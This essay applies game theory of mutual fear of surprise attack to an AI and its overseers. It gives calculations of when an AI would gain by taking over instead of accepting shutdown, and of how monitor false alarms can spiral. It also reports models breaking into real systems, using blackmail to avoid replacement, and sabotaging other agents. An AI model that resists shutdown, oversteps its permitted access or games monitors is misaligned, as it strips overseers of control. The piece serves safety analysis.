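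The result depends on Schelling's assumption that two players who can both see that peace is best will choose it. Even in the first row of his table, with baseline chances of 20 per cent, a player who expects the other to decide on an attack does better to attack too. A player can still tolerate some doubt about the other's decision. If the limit is 50 per cent and the overseers have a 20 per cent chance of attacking by accident, the AI can accept a chance of up to 37.5 per cent that they will deliberately decide to strike. If the accidental risk is 45 per cent, it can accept only about 9 per cent. Even below the limit, a higher baseline chance therefore leaves less room for doubt about what the other side will decide.

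The baseline chances do not have to be accurate, but both sides have to know what they are. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses a modern version of the game, in which each side is either normal or a bad type that always attacks. If either side thinks it likely enough that the other is bad, both always attack, even if both are normal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that it makes no difference whether this estimate is the true probability or a belief held for some other reason. Overseers who wrongly think there is a 20 per cent chance that their AI is hostile are therefore as dangerous to it as overseers for whom that estimate is correct.

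Their version also lets *g* and *l* differ, where Schelling made them equal. The payoff from a lone strike is *g* and the payoff from being struck while waiting is −*l*, with peace at 1 and a fight at 0 as before. Schelling's general rule gives a tipping probability of (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*). If *g* and *l* are both 0.5, this is 50 per cent. If *l* rises to 4.5, because a surprise attack would be disastrous for the victim, the tipping probability falls to 10 per cent, although the attacker gains no more than before.

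The result can fail when the sides know different things. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) show in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* that even slight differences in what each side observes can prevent cooperation between sides that both prefer peace. The result can also fail when fear makes people more likely to attack without calculating whether they should, as may happen when they have to act on false alarms.

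Other theorists have confirmed that a first-strike advantage alone does not make a crisis unstable. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) identified four conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though striking first is an advantage. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) considers more than two nuclear powers. With *M* powers, a crisis is completely stable if the other conditions hold and the chance of war needed to justify a first strike is above (*M* − 1) / *M*, which is 50 per cent for two powers, 67 for three and 75 for four.

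An AI that would strike first only when it saw at least a 67 per cent chance of being attacked would be above the limit for two powers, but overseers who would strike at 14 per cent would be far below it. The two sides could still avoid fighting, because Powell's condition is sufficient for peace but not necessary. The condition also suggests that peace becomes harder to guarantee when a company, a government and an AI can each strike independently.

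### An AI that might be shut down at any time

Schelling's players get one payoff when the game ends, whereas the AI in Saklakov's model earns a reward at every step it stays in service and faces the same probability *p* of shutdown each time.

With a reward of 1 per step, a takeover cost of *C* and a discount factor of γ (the weight the AI gives each step relative to the one before), his formula compares two values:

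Value of staying in service: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

Value of taking over: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*.

The AI is better off taking over if *C* is less than γ / (1 − γ) minus the value of staying in service. For the patient AI in the earlier example, with γ at 0.99 and *p* at 1 per cent, that difference is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75 steps of reward. If *C* were 50, a takeover would leave it slightly worse off than staying in service. An AI with γ at 0.5 would not take over even if *C* were zero and the risk of shutdown were 50 per cent at each step, because it would give up a whole step of reward for a future it hardly values.

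Saklakov shows that if a takeover carries no penalty, the AI gains from it whenever its discount factor γ is above (1 − √*p*) / (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + √*p*). For a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the limit is about 0.91. Even with no risk of shutdown, an AI with that discount factor values its whole future at only about 11 steps of reward, so an AI does not have to be extremely patient for a small but permanent risk to matter to it. Saklakov leaves the length of a step open, though. With a 1 per cent risk every month, an AI has an 89 per cent chance of surviving a year, but with the same risk every day, the chance is less than 3 per cent.

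In Saklakov's model, the AI either takes over immediately or never does. Waiting cannot help it, because the losses from a takeover attempt and the chance of success stay the same while the risk of shutdown continues. As Saklakov acknowledges, this changes if the AI is becoming more capable, since it might then wait for a better opportunity. An assessor should therefore not infer a high tipping probability from an AI's inaction.

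### What happens when the risk of shutdown changes

Holding *p* fixed is a serious weakness in a model of mutual fear, because *p* will change as the overseers become more or less frightened. Saklakov is also wrong to call shutdown the overseers' dominant strategy whenever the AI loses nothing by a takeover. In his own payoff table, the overseers do better to trust an AI that cooperates, so shutdown is their best response only if they expect the AI to fight.

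Saklakov's formula can still show how much fear it takes to make the AI strike first, if one solves it for *p* instead of *C*. Saklakov does not do this, so the results below are new calculations. They assume an AI with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Cost of a takeover, in steps of reward | Risk of shutdown per step above which a takeover pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.35% |
| 50 | 1.05% |
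| 75 | 3.2% |
| 90 | 10.2% |

If the AI would lose 50 steps of reward by taking over, it stays in service when the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent and attacks when the risk is 1.1 per cent. Nobody could estimate that risk, or the AI's own estimate of it, so precisely. An assessor who finds a system this close to its tipping probability should treat it as one that might attack. If the AI would lose 98 steps or more, it never gains by attacking, even when it is certain that it will be shut down after the current step.

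A shutdown risk that the AI expects to end gives it much less reason to strike first than a permanent one. Suppose the AI faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown for the first 20 steps and none after that, perhaps because its overseers have put it on trial. Staying in service is then worth about 83.5 instead of 50.25, and the highest takeover cost it would accept falls from 48.75 to about 15.5. Saklakov does not make this calculation either, and it depends on the AI believing that the trial will end.

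The formula can also take account of the risk of failure, which Saklakov leaves out. Suppose that a takeover costs nothing and that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. Success is worth 99 to it, so the chance of success it needs is the value of staying in service divided by 99. These figures too are an extension of Saklakov's model and do not appear in his paper:

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of staying in service | Chance of success needed |
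|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 17% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5% |

If the risk of shutdown were 20 per cent per step, the AI would attempt a takeover even with a one-in-twenty chance of success. An AI with a one-in-five chance would stay in service at a risk of 1 per cent per step, but would attempt a takeover once the risk reached about 4.1 per cent. So overseers cannot rely on an AI's weakness alone to keep it peaceful. A weak AI may hold back because it has a lot to lose, but it has less to lose as shutdown becomes more likely.

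All these figures assume that a shutdown request from its overseers doesn't change how much the AI wants to keep running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* challenges a similar assumption in Thornley's theorems. It compares an AI to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down when asked. The request could also change what the AI expects to happen if it stays on, since people who ask for a shutdown may well have noticed something dangerous.

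Saklakov allows for an AI that cares about people by giving takeover a penalty so large that it is never worthwhile. He mentions that an AI might be mostly aligned with human values and still have a small incentive to take over, but he does not model that case. Suppose that a takeover carries no penalty and is certain to succeed, but the AI values each step of running against its overseers' wishes half as much as a step in service. The takeover is then worth 49.5 instead of 99, and the AI attacks once the risk of shutdown exceeds about 1.03 per cent per step. If it did not care what its overseers wanted, the threshold would be 0.01 per cent. Partial respect for their wishes would therefore make it accept about a hundred times the risk of shutdown, but it would still attack at a risk of 2 per cent.

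## How false alarms make each side's fear raise the other's

In Schelling's game each player either strikes or waits, so rising fear changes nothing until it reaches the tipping probability. Fear can compound only if a side's chance of attacking rises gradually with its estimate of the danger. Schelling found three ways this can happen: the players may be nervous, a group may decide by vote, or a side may rely on an error-prone warning system.

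### Nervousness and votes

A nervous householder may fire at a burglar without meaning to, and he is more likely to do so the more he expects to be shot at. The burglar notices his nervousness and becomes nervous too, which frightens the householder further. Schelling described this with a pair of equations in which each man's nervousness depends on the other's. The equations produced a spiral of fear, but only by treating nervousness as an involuntary physical reaction. Schelling could not see why a rational player who learned something alarming would decide to shoot "somewhat more probably".

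A language model may act differently each time it meets the same situation, because it picks its words partly at random. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Its researchers replayed part of one run many times. The model stopped in 90 per cent of the replays if a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch came just before its next step, in 40 per cent if the reminder came three steps earlier, and in none without a reminder. The experiment suggests that what a model has just read can change its chance of a harmful action by degrees, though it did not measure fear.

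Schelling admitted that he had left out a calming possibility, that a player may fail to shoot when he should. For example, the burglar's ammunition might be wet, and the householder might know it. Overseers can also fail to act when they should. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January 2026, and its staff found it only after noticing in August that the search had been incomplete. An AI that knew about such delays would have less reason to expect a prompt shutdown.

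A committee can also respond by degrees, even if every member follows a fixed rule, because members may have different tipping probabilities and chance affects who turns up to vote. Suppose five people decide on a shutdown by a majority of those present, and a tie leaves the AI running. Their tipping probabilities are 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing the meeting. These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are assumed.

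| Estimated chance that the AI attacks | Members in favour of shutdown | Chance that the committee votes for shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 12% | 2 | 7% |
| 22% | 3 | 65% |
| 35% | 4 | 98% |

The chance of a shutdown rises fastest in the middle, where 10 more points of fear add 58 points to it. It would rise even more abruptly if the committee's members agreed more closely.

### How a warning system passes fear on

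Schelling called an imperfect warning system the rational, mechanical counterpart of nervousness. Such a system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but with a given system, missing fewer attacks means accepting more false alarms.

Suppose one side comes to think an attack is more likely. Missing a real attack now seems more dangerous than reacting to a false alarm, so it starts to act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. The other side sees that its own risk of being attacked has risen, and it too starts to act on weaker evidence. All this can happen without either side deciding to attack or becoming more hostile.

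For example, a monitor might review each task an AI carries out, catching 90 per cent of real takeover attempts and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless tasks. If the overseers believe that one task in 1,000 is a real attempt, they would expect 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 tasks, so about 8 per cent of alarms would be correct. If they come to believe that the rate is one in 500, they would expect 180 correct alarms and 998 false ones, so about 15 per cent would be correct.

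The overseers in the earlier example are better off striking once they think an attack is more than about 14 per cent likely. At first, an alarm leads them to investigate. After their suspicion doubles, the same alarm leads them to shut the AI down, even if neither the monitor nor the AI has changed.

By the same calculation, the overseers need weaker evidence to shut the AI down when they already think an attempt is more likely. If they put the chance at one in 1,000, the evidence must be at least 167 times as likely to appear in a real attempt as in a harmless task. At one in 500, 83 times as likely is enough, and at one in 100, about 17 times. An alarm from this monitor is 90 times as likely in a real attempt, so it justifies a shutdown at one in 500 but not at one in 1,000.

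A false alarm now gets a harmless AI shut down, when before it led only to an inspection. If each task carries a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an AI that expects at least 110 more tasks faces a total risk above its own tipping probability, as it did when the same risk applied each month.

### When the spiral settles and when it runs away

How far the process goes depends on each side's reaction slope, meaning how much its chance of attacking rises when the other side's chance rises by one point. Suppose that each side has a baseline chance of attack of 2 per cent, and that the AI's slope is 0.5 and the overseers' is 0.8. The chances settle where both of these equations hold:

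AI's chance = 2% + 0.5 × overseers' chance

Overseers' chance = 2% + 0.8 × AI's chance

The solution is a risk of 5 per cent for the AI and 6 per cent for the overseers. Fear more than doubles both risks but raises them no further. Steeper slopes give a very different result.

| AI's slope | Overseers' slope | Product of the slopes | AI's chance of attack | Overseers' chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
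| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 38% | 40% |

The product of the slopes is the fraction of a shock that returns to the side where it began. Suppose a malfunction adds one point to the AI's chance of attack. With slopes of 0.5 and 0.8, the overseers' chance rises by 0.8, which adds 0.4 to the AI's, which adds 0.32 to the overseers', and so on. In total, the AI's chance rises by 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. With slopes of 0.9 and 1.0, it rises by 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10 points. The ratio of the total rise to the initial shock is the multiplier, which Schelling knew from Keynesian economics, where one person's spending becomes another's income, part of which is spent again.

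If the product of the two slopes is 1 or more, each round of increases is at least as large as the one before, and the chances of attack climb until an attack is certain or something weakens one side's reactions. Schelling's condition for a stable standoff is therefore that the product is below 1. A standoff can be stable even if one side is jumpy. For example, overseers with a slope of 3 are in a stable standoff with an AI whose slope is 0.2, because the product is 0.6.

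A spiral can cause a war even if it doesn't grow without limit. In the steepest case in the table, the overseers respond first to the AI's 2 per cent chance of attack, then the AI responds to them, and so on. The AI's chance of attack rises from 2 per cent to 5.6, 8.8, 11.8 and then 14.4, which is above the overseers' tipping probability, so they strike on purpose. In the game where each side simply strikes or waits, two baseline chances of 2 per cent would have been harmless.

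Slopes can also change along a curve, as the committee's do. Wilson solved Schelling's equations for a simple assumed relation between detection and false alarms, and the two sides' curves crossed twice. The chances of attack return to the higher crossing after a small disturbance, but any disturbance from the lower one grows. An assessor who measures slopes in a calm period may therefore learn little about a crisis.

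A slope can even be negative, meaning that one side becomes more careful as the other becomes more dangerous. Schelling showed that this can happen when the more dangerous side also becomes more alert, because an attack launched on a false alarm is then more likely to meet a prepared opponent and leave the attacker worse off.

His main version assumes that each side reacts to the other's current readiness without foreseeing the other's next reaction. Foresight does not necessarily help. He also considered two players who understand each other's warning equipment but cannot see its settings, and they can end up at the same point. Both would be better off with less sensitive settings, but a side that relaxed alone would only make itself easier to surprise.

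### Why better warning can help or harm

Schelling warned that some improvements in accuracy would be "perverse" and leave both sides with more false attacks. This can happen to the overseers who believe that one task in 500 is a takeover attempt. Their monitor keeps catching 90 per cent of real attempts as its engineers gradually reduce the share of harmless tasks it flags.

| Harmless tasks flagged | Chance that an alarm is right | Overseers' response | Harmless tasks that end in shutdown |
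|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | Investigate | None |
| 1% | 15% | Shut down | 1% |
| 0.1% | 64% | Shut down | 0.1% |

The first improvement makes alarms just credible enough to act on, so mistaken shutdowns rise from none to 1 per cent of harmless tasks. With the payoffs in the earlier example, the overseers still gain slightly. In 100,000 tasks, stopping 180 real attempts gains them 10,800 points and 998 mistaken shutdowns lose them 9,980, for a net gain of 820. But this doesn't include the AI's reaction to a 1 per cent risk of shutdown on every task, and even a small reaction could easily erase the gain. The second improvement leaves both sides better off than the first.

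The time available to check an alarm matters as well as the alarm's accuracy. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that wars are caused not by accidents but by the decisions that accidents trigger. Keeping bombers in the air may well cause more accidents, yet it could make accidental war less likely, because a country whose bombers are safe from surprise attack can check an alarm before acting on it. Its opponent, knowing this, can wait too. Likewise, a monitor that raises many false alarms is fairly harmless if the overseers have an hour to look into each one, while a monitor that raises far fewer is dangerous if they believe they have ten seconds.

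In his 1958 paper, Schelling considered two sides with the same payoffs and the same baseline chance of attack. He concluded that if they had to use identical warning systems, their best bargain would be to have none. Whatever one side gained by avoiding surprise, the other would lose, while false alarms would hurt both.

This advice does not carry over to an AI and its overseers. People could lose far more in a surprise takeover than the AI would gain, so monitoring is not just a transfer from one side to the other. Schelling himself found that when the baseline chances of attack are unequal, the side less likely to attack may want some warning even if the other side gets the same. His result still helps explain why each side, deciding alone, will probably make its alarms too sensitive, since it ignores the fear that its own false alarms cause.

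Outsiders make it harder for either side to relax its precautions. Schelling compared the problem to two armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building. Each would be safer if the other were slower to shoot, but both have to worry about burglars. A company that loosened its monitoring to reassure its AI might miss a human intruder who was using the AI's account. Schelling credited the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns with the point that a third party could deliberately start a war by staging an attack whose origin was unclear. A hacker who wanted a company to delete its best model could similarly stage an attack that might have come from the model.

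### Why agreed alarm thresholds are hard to verify

The two sides could try to agree on how much evidence each will require before it acts. But as Schelling saw, such a threshold is mostly a fact about future decisions. An inspector can't examine how long a frightened commander will wait to be sure, as he could examine a radar station. If one side breaks the agreement, the result may be war, after which nobody can claim damages. A government may also be unwilling to admit that there is any baseline chance it will attack, which makes that chance awkward to negotiate about.

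A company could publish a rule against deleting the AI in response to an alarm until two people have investigated it. The AI could perhaps confirm that the rule exists and that staff have followed it so far, but not that they would follow it in a severe crisis.

Overseers have a harder time learning the AI's thresholds, because nobody can yet read them from a model's internal workings with confidence, and asking the model is unreliable. In one experiment, Anthropic paused its replays and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13 per cent of the time in the ordinary case, but 27 per cent when promised that its answer was a private note. Anthropic also withdrew its first account of the incidents because the account relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

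As a fallback, Schelling proposed that both sides work on the equipment, which others can inspect, and leave the settings alone. The richer side might even pay for a better warning system for the other, to protect itself from the other's false alarms. Overseers could similarly give an AI a secure way to check whether a notice about its future is genuine.

### The AI's own warning system

An AI may find signs of a coming strike in the messages, files and news it reads, such as an email about a replacement model or a schedule for retraining. A sudden loss of permissions or a request to hand over its work would also be signs. Many of these also occur in ordinary business, so false alarms would be common.

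Signs of danger to an AI also appear in tests. Anthropic has run fictional scenarios in which models learned that they were about to be replaced, and some used blackmail to try to prevent it. An AI therefore has to judge both whether a sign of danger is real or staged and whether it means a shutdown.

Present models are only moderately good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Li and colleagues regard these results as an upper limit, since a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. In a separate trial, six models rated only real coding sessions, from 0 for real use to 1 for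 a test, and the average score was about 0.5. The direct questions may have raised that score by suggesting the possibility of a test.

Harmless requests can lead a model to think it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that when GPT-5.2 mistook real users for evaluators, the users were mostly trying out its abilities for fun or asking for help with schoolwork. Telling a model that it is serving real users only partly corrects the mistake. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this in their instructions still put the chance of a test at between 15 and 55 per cent.

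An AI is probably least reliable when the stakes are highest. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many dangerous situations arise in tests but rarely in current use, so a model that meets one could reasonably suspect a test. Suppose overseers send nine fake deletion notices for every real one. An AI that cannot tell them apart should give each notice a 10 per cent chance of being real, far below the 67 per cent at which the AI in the earlier example would strike. Frequent testing could therefore make an AI slower to react to a real threat.

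An AI can frighten its overseers by mistaking a test for a real situation, or a real situation for a test. If it fights back against a staged deletion that it believes is real, the overseers learn that it might also resist a real one, and they raise their estimate of the danger. If it takes a real situation for a test, it may do real damage while believing that nothing is at stake.

The second mistake seems to have contributed to the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents. Its model, Mythos 5, had reached the real internet during a supposedly sealed exercise. When researchers later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had recognised about 1 per cent as real. Anthropic doubts that this was an honest error, because the model read the evidence in ways that let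 it continue its task. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was real reliably stopped it from continuing by the same route.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The calculations above treat the two sides' errors as separate, but here the model's error caused the monitor's. Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring. This is the kind of step that makes up a spiral, though nothing suggests that any model has responded to it.

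### Signs that a spiral is under way

An assessor can start by comparing how the overseers respond to similar alarms over time. If the kind of alarm that led to an inspection in March leads to a shutdown in June, the overseers now require less evidence to shut the system down. They may have good reason for this, so the assessor can then check how many alarms turn out to be correct.

The total number of alarms is a poor guide to whether the AI has become more dangerous. In the example above, if real attempts doubled from one task in 1,000 to one in 500, alarms would rise only 8 per cent, from 1,089 to 1,178 per 100,000 tasks, but the share that proved correct would nearly double. A sharp rise in alarms with no rise in that share therefore suggests that the overseers have made the monitor more sensitive, not that the AI has become more dangerous.

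The corresponding change in the AI would be to act defensively on weaker signs of a threat. A model that once hid files only after an explicit deletion notice might start hiding them when it came across a plan for its successor. An assessor can test for this by staging signs of different strengths, but a model that recognises the tests may behave differently in them.

Timing helps to distinguish a spiral from two sides reacting separately to outside events. In a spiral, new restrictions follow the AI's latest evasions, and new evasions follow the latest restrictions. The size of the steps shows whether the spiral is dying out, because each side's next increase is its last one multiplied by the product of the two slopes. With slopes of 0.5 and 0.8, each increase is 40 per cent of the last, so the process soon dies out. With slopes of 0.9 and 1.0, it is 90 per cent, so the process dies out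 more slowly. If the steps are growing, the product is above 1.

A standoff that stays tense after its cause has gone is another warning sign. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* describes how two sides on high alert may both know the emergency is over, yet the first to relax gives the other a good opportunity to attack. While they remain on alert, false alarms are more frequent and more likely to be taken seriously. Temporary restrictions that nobody will lift after an investigation has cleared the AI would fit this pattern.

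The clearest recorded case so far involves only AI systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents whose instructions conflicted and who got in one another's way. All the models tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, using steadily more aggressive methods. In some runs the agents managed to tell each other what they were trying to do, realised their instructions conflicted, and stopped.

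## How doubt about the other side's aims can spread fear

Doubt about the other side's aims can gradually raise a side's chance of attacking, as nerves, committee votes and faulty alarms do. This can happen even if both sides are calm and have perfect alarms. An AI that can only guess what its overseers want has to consider a range of possible overseers, from some who would shut it down regardless to some who almost never would. The more the overseers expect the AI to attack, the more of these possible overseers would strike first.

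### A model in which each side knows only its own aims

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) analyzes the effects of this doubt in a game where two players decide simultaneously whether to arm. Each has its own cost of arming, *c*, which may be money or a leader's dislike of confrontation. Neither knows the other's cost, but both know how costs are distributed. If only one player arms, it gains µ and the other loses *d*.

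| | Other side arms | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms** | −*c* | µ − *c* |
| **Holds back** | −*d* | 0 |

Players whose cost of arming is below µ are the hostile types, who arm whatever the other side does. All other players prefer mutual restraint. Baliga and Sjöström assume that every player's cost is below *d*, so even these players would arm if they were certain that the other side was arming.

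A player's tipping probability here is (*c* − µ) / (*d* − µ), by Schelling's general rule. This is close to zero for a player whose cost *c* is only just above µ. That player wants peace, but the small chance of meeting a hostile type is enough to make it arm. This raises the share of players who arm, which tips others who are slightly more reluctant, and so on up the range of costs.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the process takes in every player if

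*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*,

where *F*(*c*) is the share of players whose cost is *c* or less. They call this the multiplier condition. It means that at every level of risk, the share of players who would arm at that risk is larger than the risk itself. An arms race is then the only equilibrium, however few hostile types there are. If the condition fails and µ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some players hold back.

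### From 5 per cent to everyone

The same calculation works when the choice is whether to strike. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, use a simple version in which costs are evenly distributed. If the costs run from 0 to 100, µ is 5 and *d* is 125, then 5 per cent of players are hostile, and the share who strike when they expect an attack with probability *x* is 5% + 1.2*x*. If *d* is 65, the share is 5% + 0.6*x*.

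| Round of reasoning | Share who strike, 5% + 1.2*x* | Share who strike, 5% + 0.6*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 8% |
| 3 | 18% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 27% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 37% | 11.5% |
| 9 | 100% | 12.4% |

In the first round, only the hostile types strike. A player who expects this faces a 5 per cent risk of attack, which is enough to make another 6 per cent of players strike. Every player can work this out, so they all now expect an 11 per cent risk, and the next group strikes as well. With the steeper slope, every player strikes by the ninth round. These rounds are steps in the players' reasoning, so fear can spread without either side doing anything alarming. The two players are then certain to attack each other, although in about 90 per cent of such encounters neither is hostile.

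With the gentler slope, the share settles at 12.5 per cent. The 35 per cent of players with costs above 65 would hold back even if they were sure of an attack, which calms the rest. If a player starts by assuming that everyone will attack, the same reasoning lowers the estimate to 65 per cent, then 44, 31 and 24, and eventually to the same 12.5. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes these as two opposing spirals, one starting from the types who always attack and the other from the types who never do.

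If hostile types made up just 0.1 per cent of players and the slope stayed at the steeper 1.2, everyone would still strike, but only after 30 rounds of reasoning. Few people would follow an argument that far, so the prediction is weaker when hostile types are very rare.

The spread of fear also depends on how many players are nearly hostile, meaning that they would strike even at a small risk of being attacked. In a hypothetical population, 5 per cent of players are hostile, 10 per cent would strike at a risk of 5 per cent, 15 per cent at a risk of 15, 30 per cent at a risk of 30, and the remaining 40 per cent at a risk of 60. The share who strike climbs from 5 per cent to 15, 30, 60 and 100. If the second group needed a risk of 40 per cent instead of 5, nobody would follow the hostile players, and the risk could stay at 5 per cent. Fear does not spread step by step in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's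 game either, because it has only normal and bad types, with no nearly hostile ones between them.

### Why Schelling found no such spread

Schelling assumed that both players could see the payoffs and the baseline chances of attack, because otherwise he would have had to model an endless series of guesses about guesses. Baliga and Sjöström avoid this problem by assuming that both players share the same belief about how costs are distributed, and all further guesses follow from that belief.

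Schelling's result is compatible with Baliga and Sjöström's because their games differ in what each side knows about the other. In Schelling's game, each side knows the other's tipping probability, so a side that poses a risk below that figure has nothing more to fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, each side knows only the range in which that probability lies, and some opponents in that range would attack if they faced a 5 per cent risk.

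Baliga and Sjöström show that fear can spread in this way only if each side is unsure of the other's aims. In the steeper example, suppose both sides know that the overseers' cost of striking is 50. The overseers would strike only at a risk above 37.5 per cent, and just 5 per cent of possible AI systems are hostile. They can therefore hold back, and an AI that is not hostile can see this and hold back too. The same is true of any openly known cost above 11, and 89 per cent of possible overseers have a cost in that range.

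The doubt also has to cover a wide range of possible costs. If nearly all players have about the same cost, the multiplier condition fails because there are too few nearly hostile types to pass the fear on.

### When to reassure and when to threaten

In the cases so far, fear makes each side more likely to attack, but it can also make a side back down. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) show when to expect each response. In their model, two sides each hold part of a territory and can claim more. If only one makes a claim, the other can give way or fight, and the claimant may be more likely to win a fight because it moved first. If both make claims, they fight. When moving first gives a large advantage and conflict would do them little harm, a side that fears a claim becomes more likely to make one itself, which adds to the other's fear. Otherwise, a side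 that expects a claim becomes more cautious, as in the game of chicken.

The condition is demanding, as a numerical example shows. If two equally strong sides each hold half the territory and value a share at its square root, the whole is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. Each side's fear can then increase the other's only if the damage a conflict does to each side is less than about 0.21. If the damage is 0.1, moving first must also raise a side's chance of winning from 50 per cent to at least 79 per cent. The result depends on each side caring more about keeping what it has than about gaining the same amount. If the prize is worth little unless a side gets all of it, toughness deters in this model whatever the other figures are.

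When each side's fear makes the other more afraid, a show of strength makes the other side more likely to attack and reassurance makes it less likely, but when toughness deters, looking weak invites a challenge. Baliga and Sjostrom (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, found that an extremist who wants a conflict can use a public message to make both sides more aggressive in the first case but not in the second. A politician who loudly demanded that a company delete its AI might likewise frighten both the AI and the company.

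The part of the condition that requires conflict to do little damage does not carry over to shutdown and takeover. In the territorial model, a side that makes no claim of its own can always avoid a fight by giving way. Baliga and Sjöström note that if players instead feared surprise attacks that led straight to conflict, each side's fear could increase the other's even when conflict was very damaging. Deleting an AI system or seizing control from its overseers is much more like such an attack than like a claim on land.

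For an AI, the more useful test is whether it would do better to fight or to give way once it expected a strike. A threat to delete every copy of it if it fights gives it a reason to give way only if it expects to be stored when it does. If it expects deletion either way, the threat only makes it more afraid. Overseers who don't know which outcome the AI expects should be wary of threats, because a threat that fails to deter may cause the attack they wanted to prevent.

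### Why more weapons or equal strength may not bring peace

Doubt also changes the effect of weapons. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, study two armed groups that repeatedly choose between peace and attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last if it is worth more than a successful surprise attack. More weapons on both sides then always help preserve peace, because they make war more destructive even for the attacker.

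Chassang and Padro i Miquel next let each group estimate what peace is worth, with a small error. Each group attacks if its estimate is below some threshold. A group whose estimate falls right on the threshold cannot tell whether the other's is slightly above or below it, so it must assume roughly an even chance of attack. Its decision now also depends on what it would lose by being caught unprepared. For groups with equal payoffs, peace lasts only if a group would lose more by attacking when the other would not than by failing to attack when the other does, which means that each group's tipping probability is above 50 per cent. This remains true however small the errors are.

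The assumed payoffs below show what happens as both groups acquire more destructive weapons.

| Weapons | Peace | Striking alone | Both strike | Struck while waiting | Tipping probability | Does peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 80 | 40 | 25 | 57% | Yes |
| Medium | 100 | 75 | 30 | 0 | 45% | No |
| Overwhelming | 100 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 98% | Yes |

Moderately powerful weapons make a surprise attack slightly less attractive, but they hurt an unprepared victim much more. Overwhelming weapons leave so little for anyone that it hardly matters who strikes first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest this may be why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

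Fear of surprise attack can be more dangerous between groups of equal strength than between unequal ones. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one, so neither has much reason to attack preemptively. The weaker group must still be able to make attacking it unprofitable, or the stronger one will attack for gain. An AI might do this without weapons if its overseers would lose valuable work by deleting it. On this reasoning, the danger from fear is probably greatest as an AI's power approaches that of its overseers.

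When payoffs differ, peace lasts under Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition only if the two tipping probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent. The overseers and AI in the earlier example had tipping probabilities of 14 and 67 per cent, which add up to 81. In Schelling's analysis, they could stay at peace when the baseline chances were known to be 10 and 20 per cent. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, they would fight if each had even a slightly different view of what peace was worth.

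### What raises or lowers the share believed hostile

Overseers who cannot check an AI's goals have to consider that it may be hostile or nearly hostile. A nearly hostile system would rather stay in service but would attack if it faced even a small risk of shutdown. Better knowledge of how training shapes goals would help most if it ruled out nearly hostile systems. Tests of how models react to threats can also narrow the range of possible goals.

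The AI's doubts differ from its overseers'. It can read their policies and the record of what they did with earlier models, but it can't see what they would do in an emergency. Fear spreads this way only if both sides have doubts, so making the overseers' aims clear could be enough to stop it, and is probably easier than making the AI's aims clear. Talking might also help, since Baliga and Sjöström find that exchanging messages can nearly always prevent an arms race if hostile types are rare enough.

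The chance that an AI system is hostile is harder to estimate when many copies of one model are running. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one was hostile would be 63 per cent. Copies of the same trained model probably share their goals, so the chance may be much nearer 0.1 per cent, but if one copy were hostile, the rest probably would be too.

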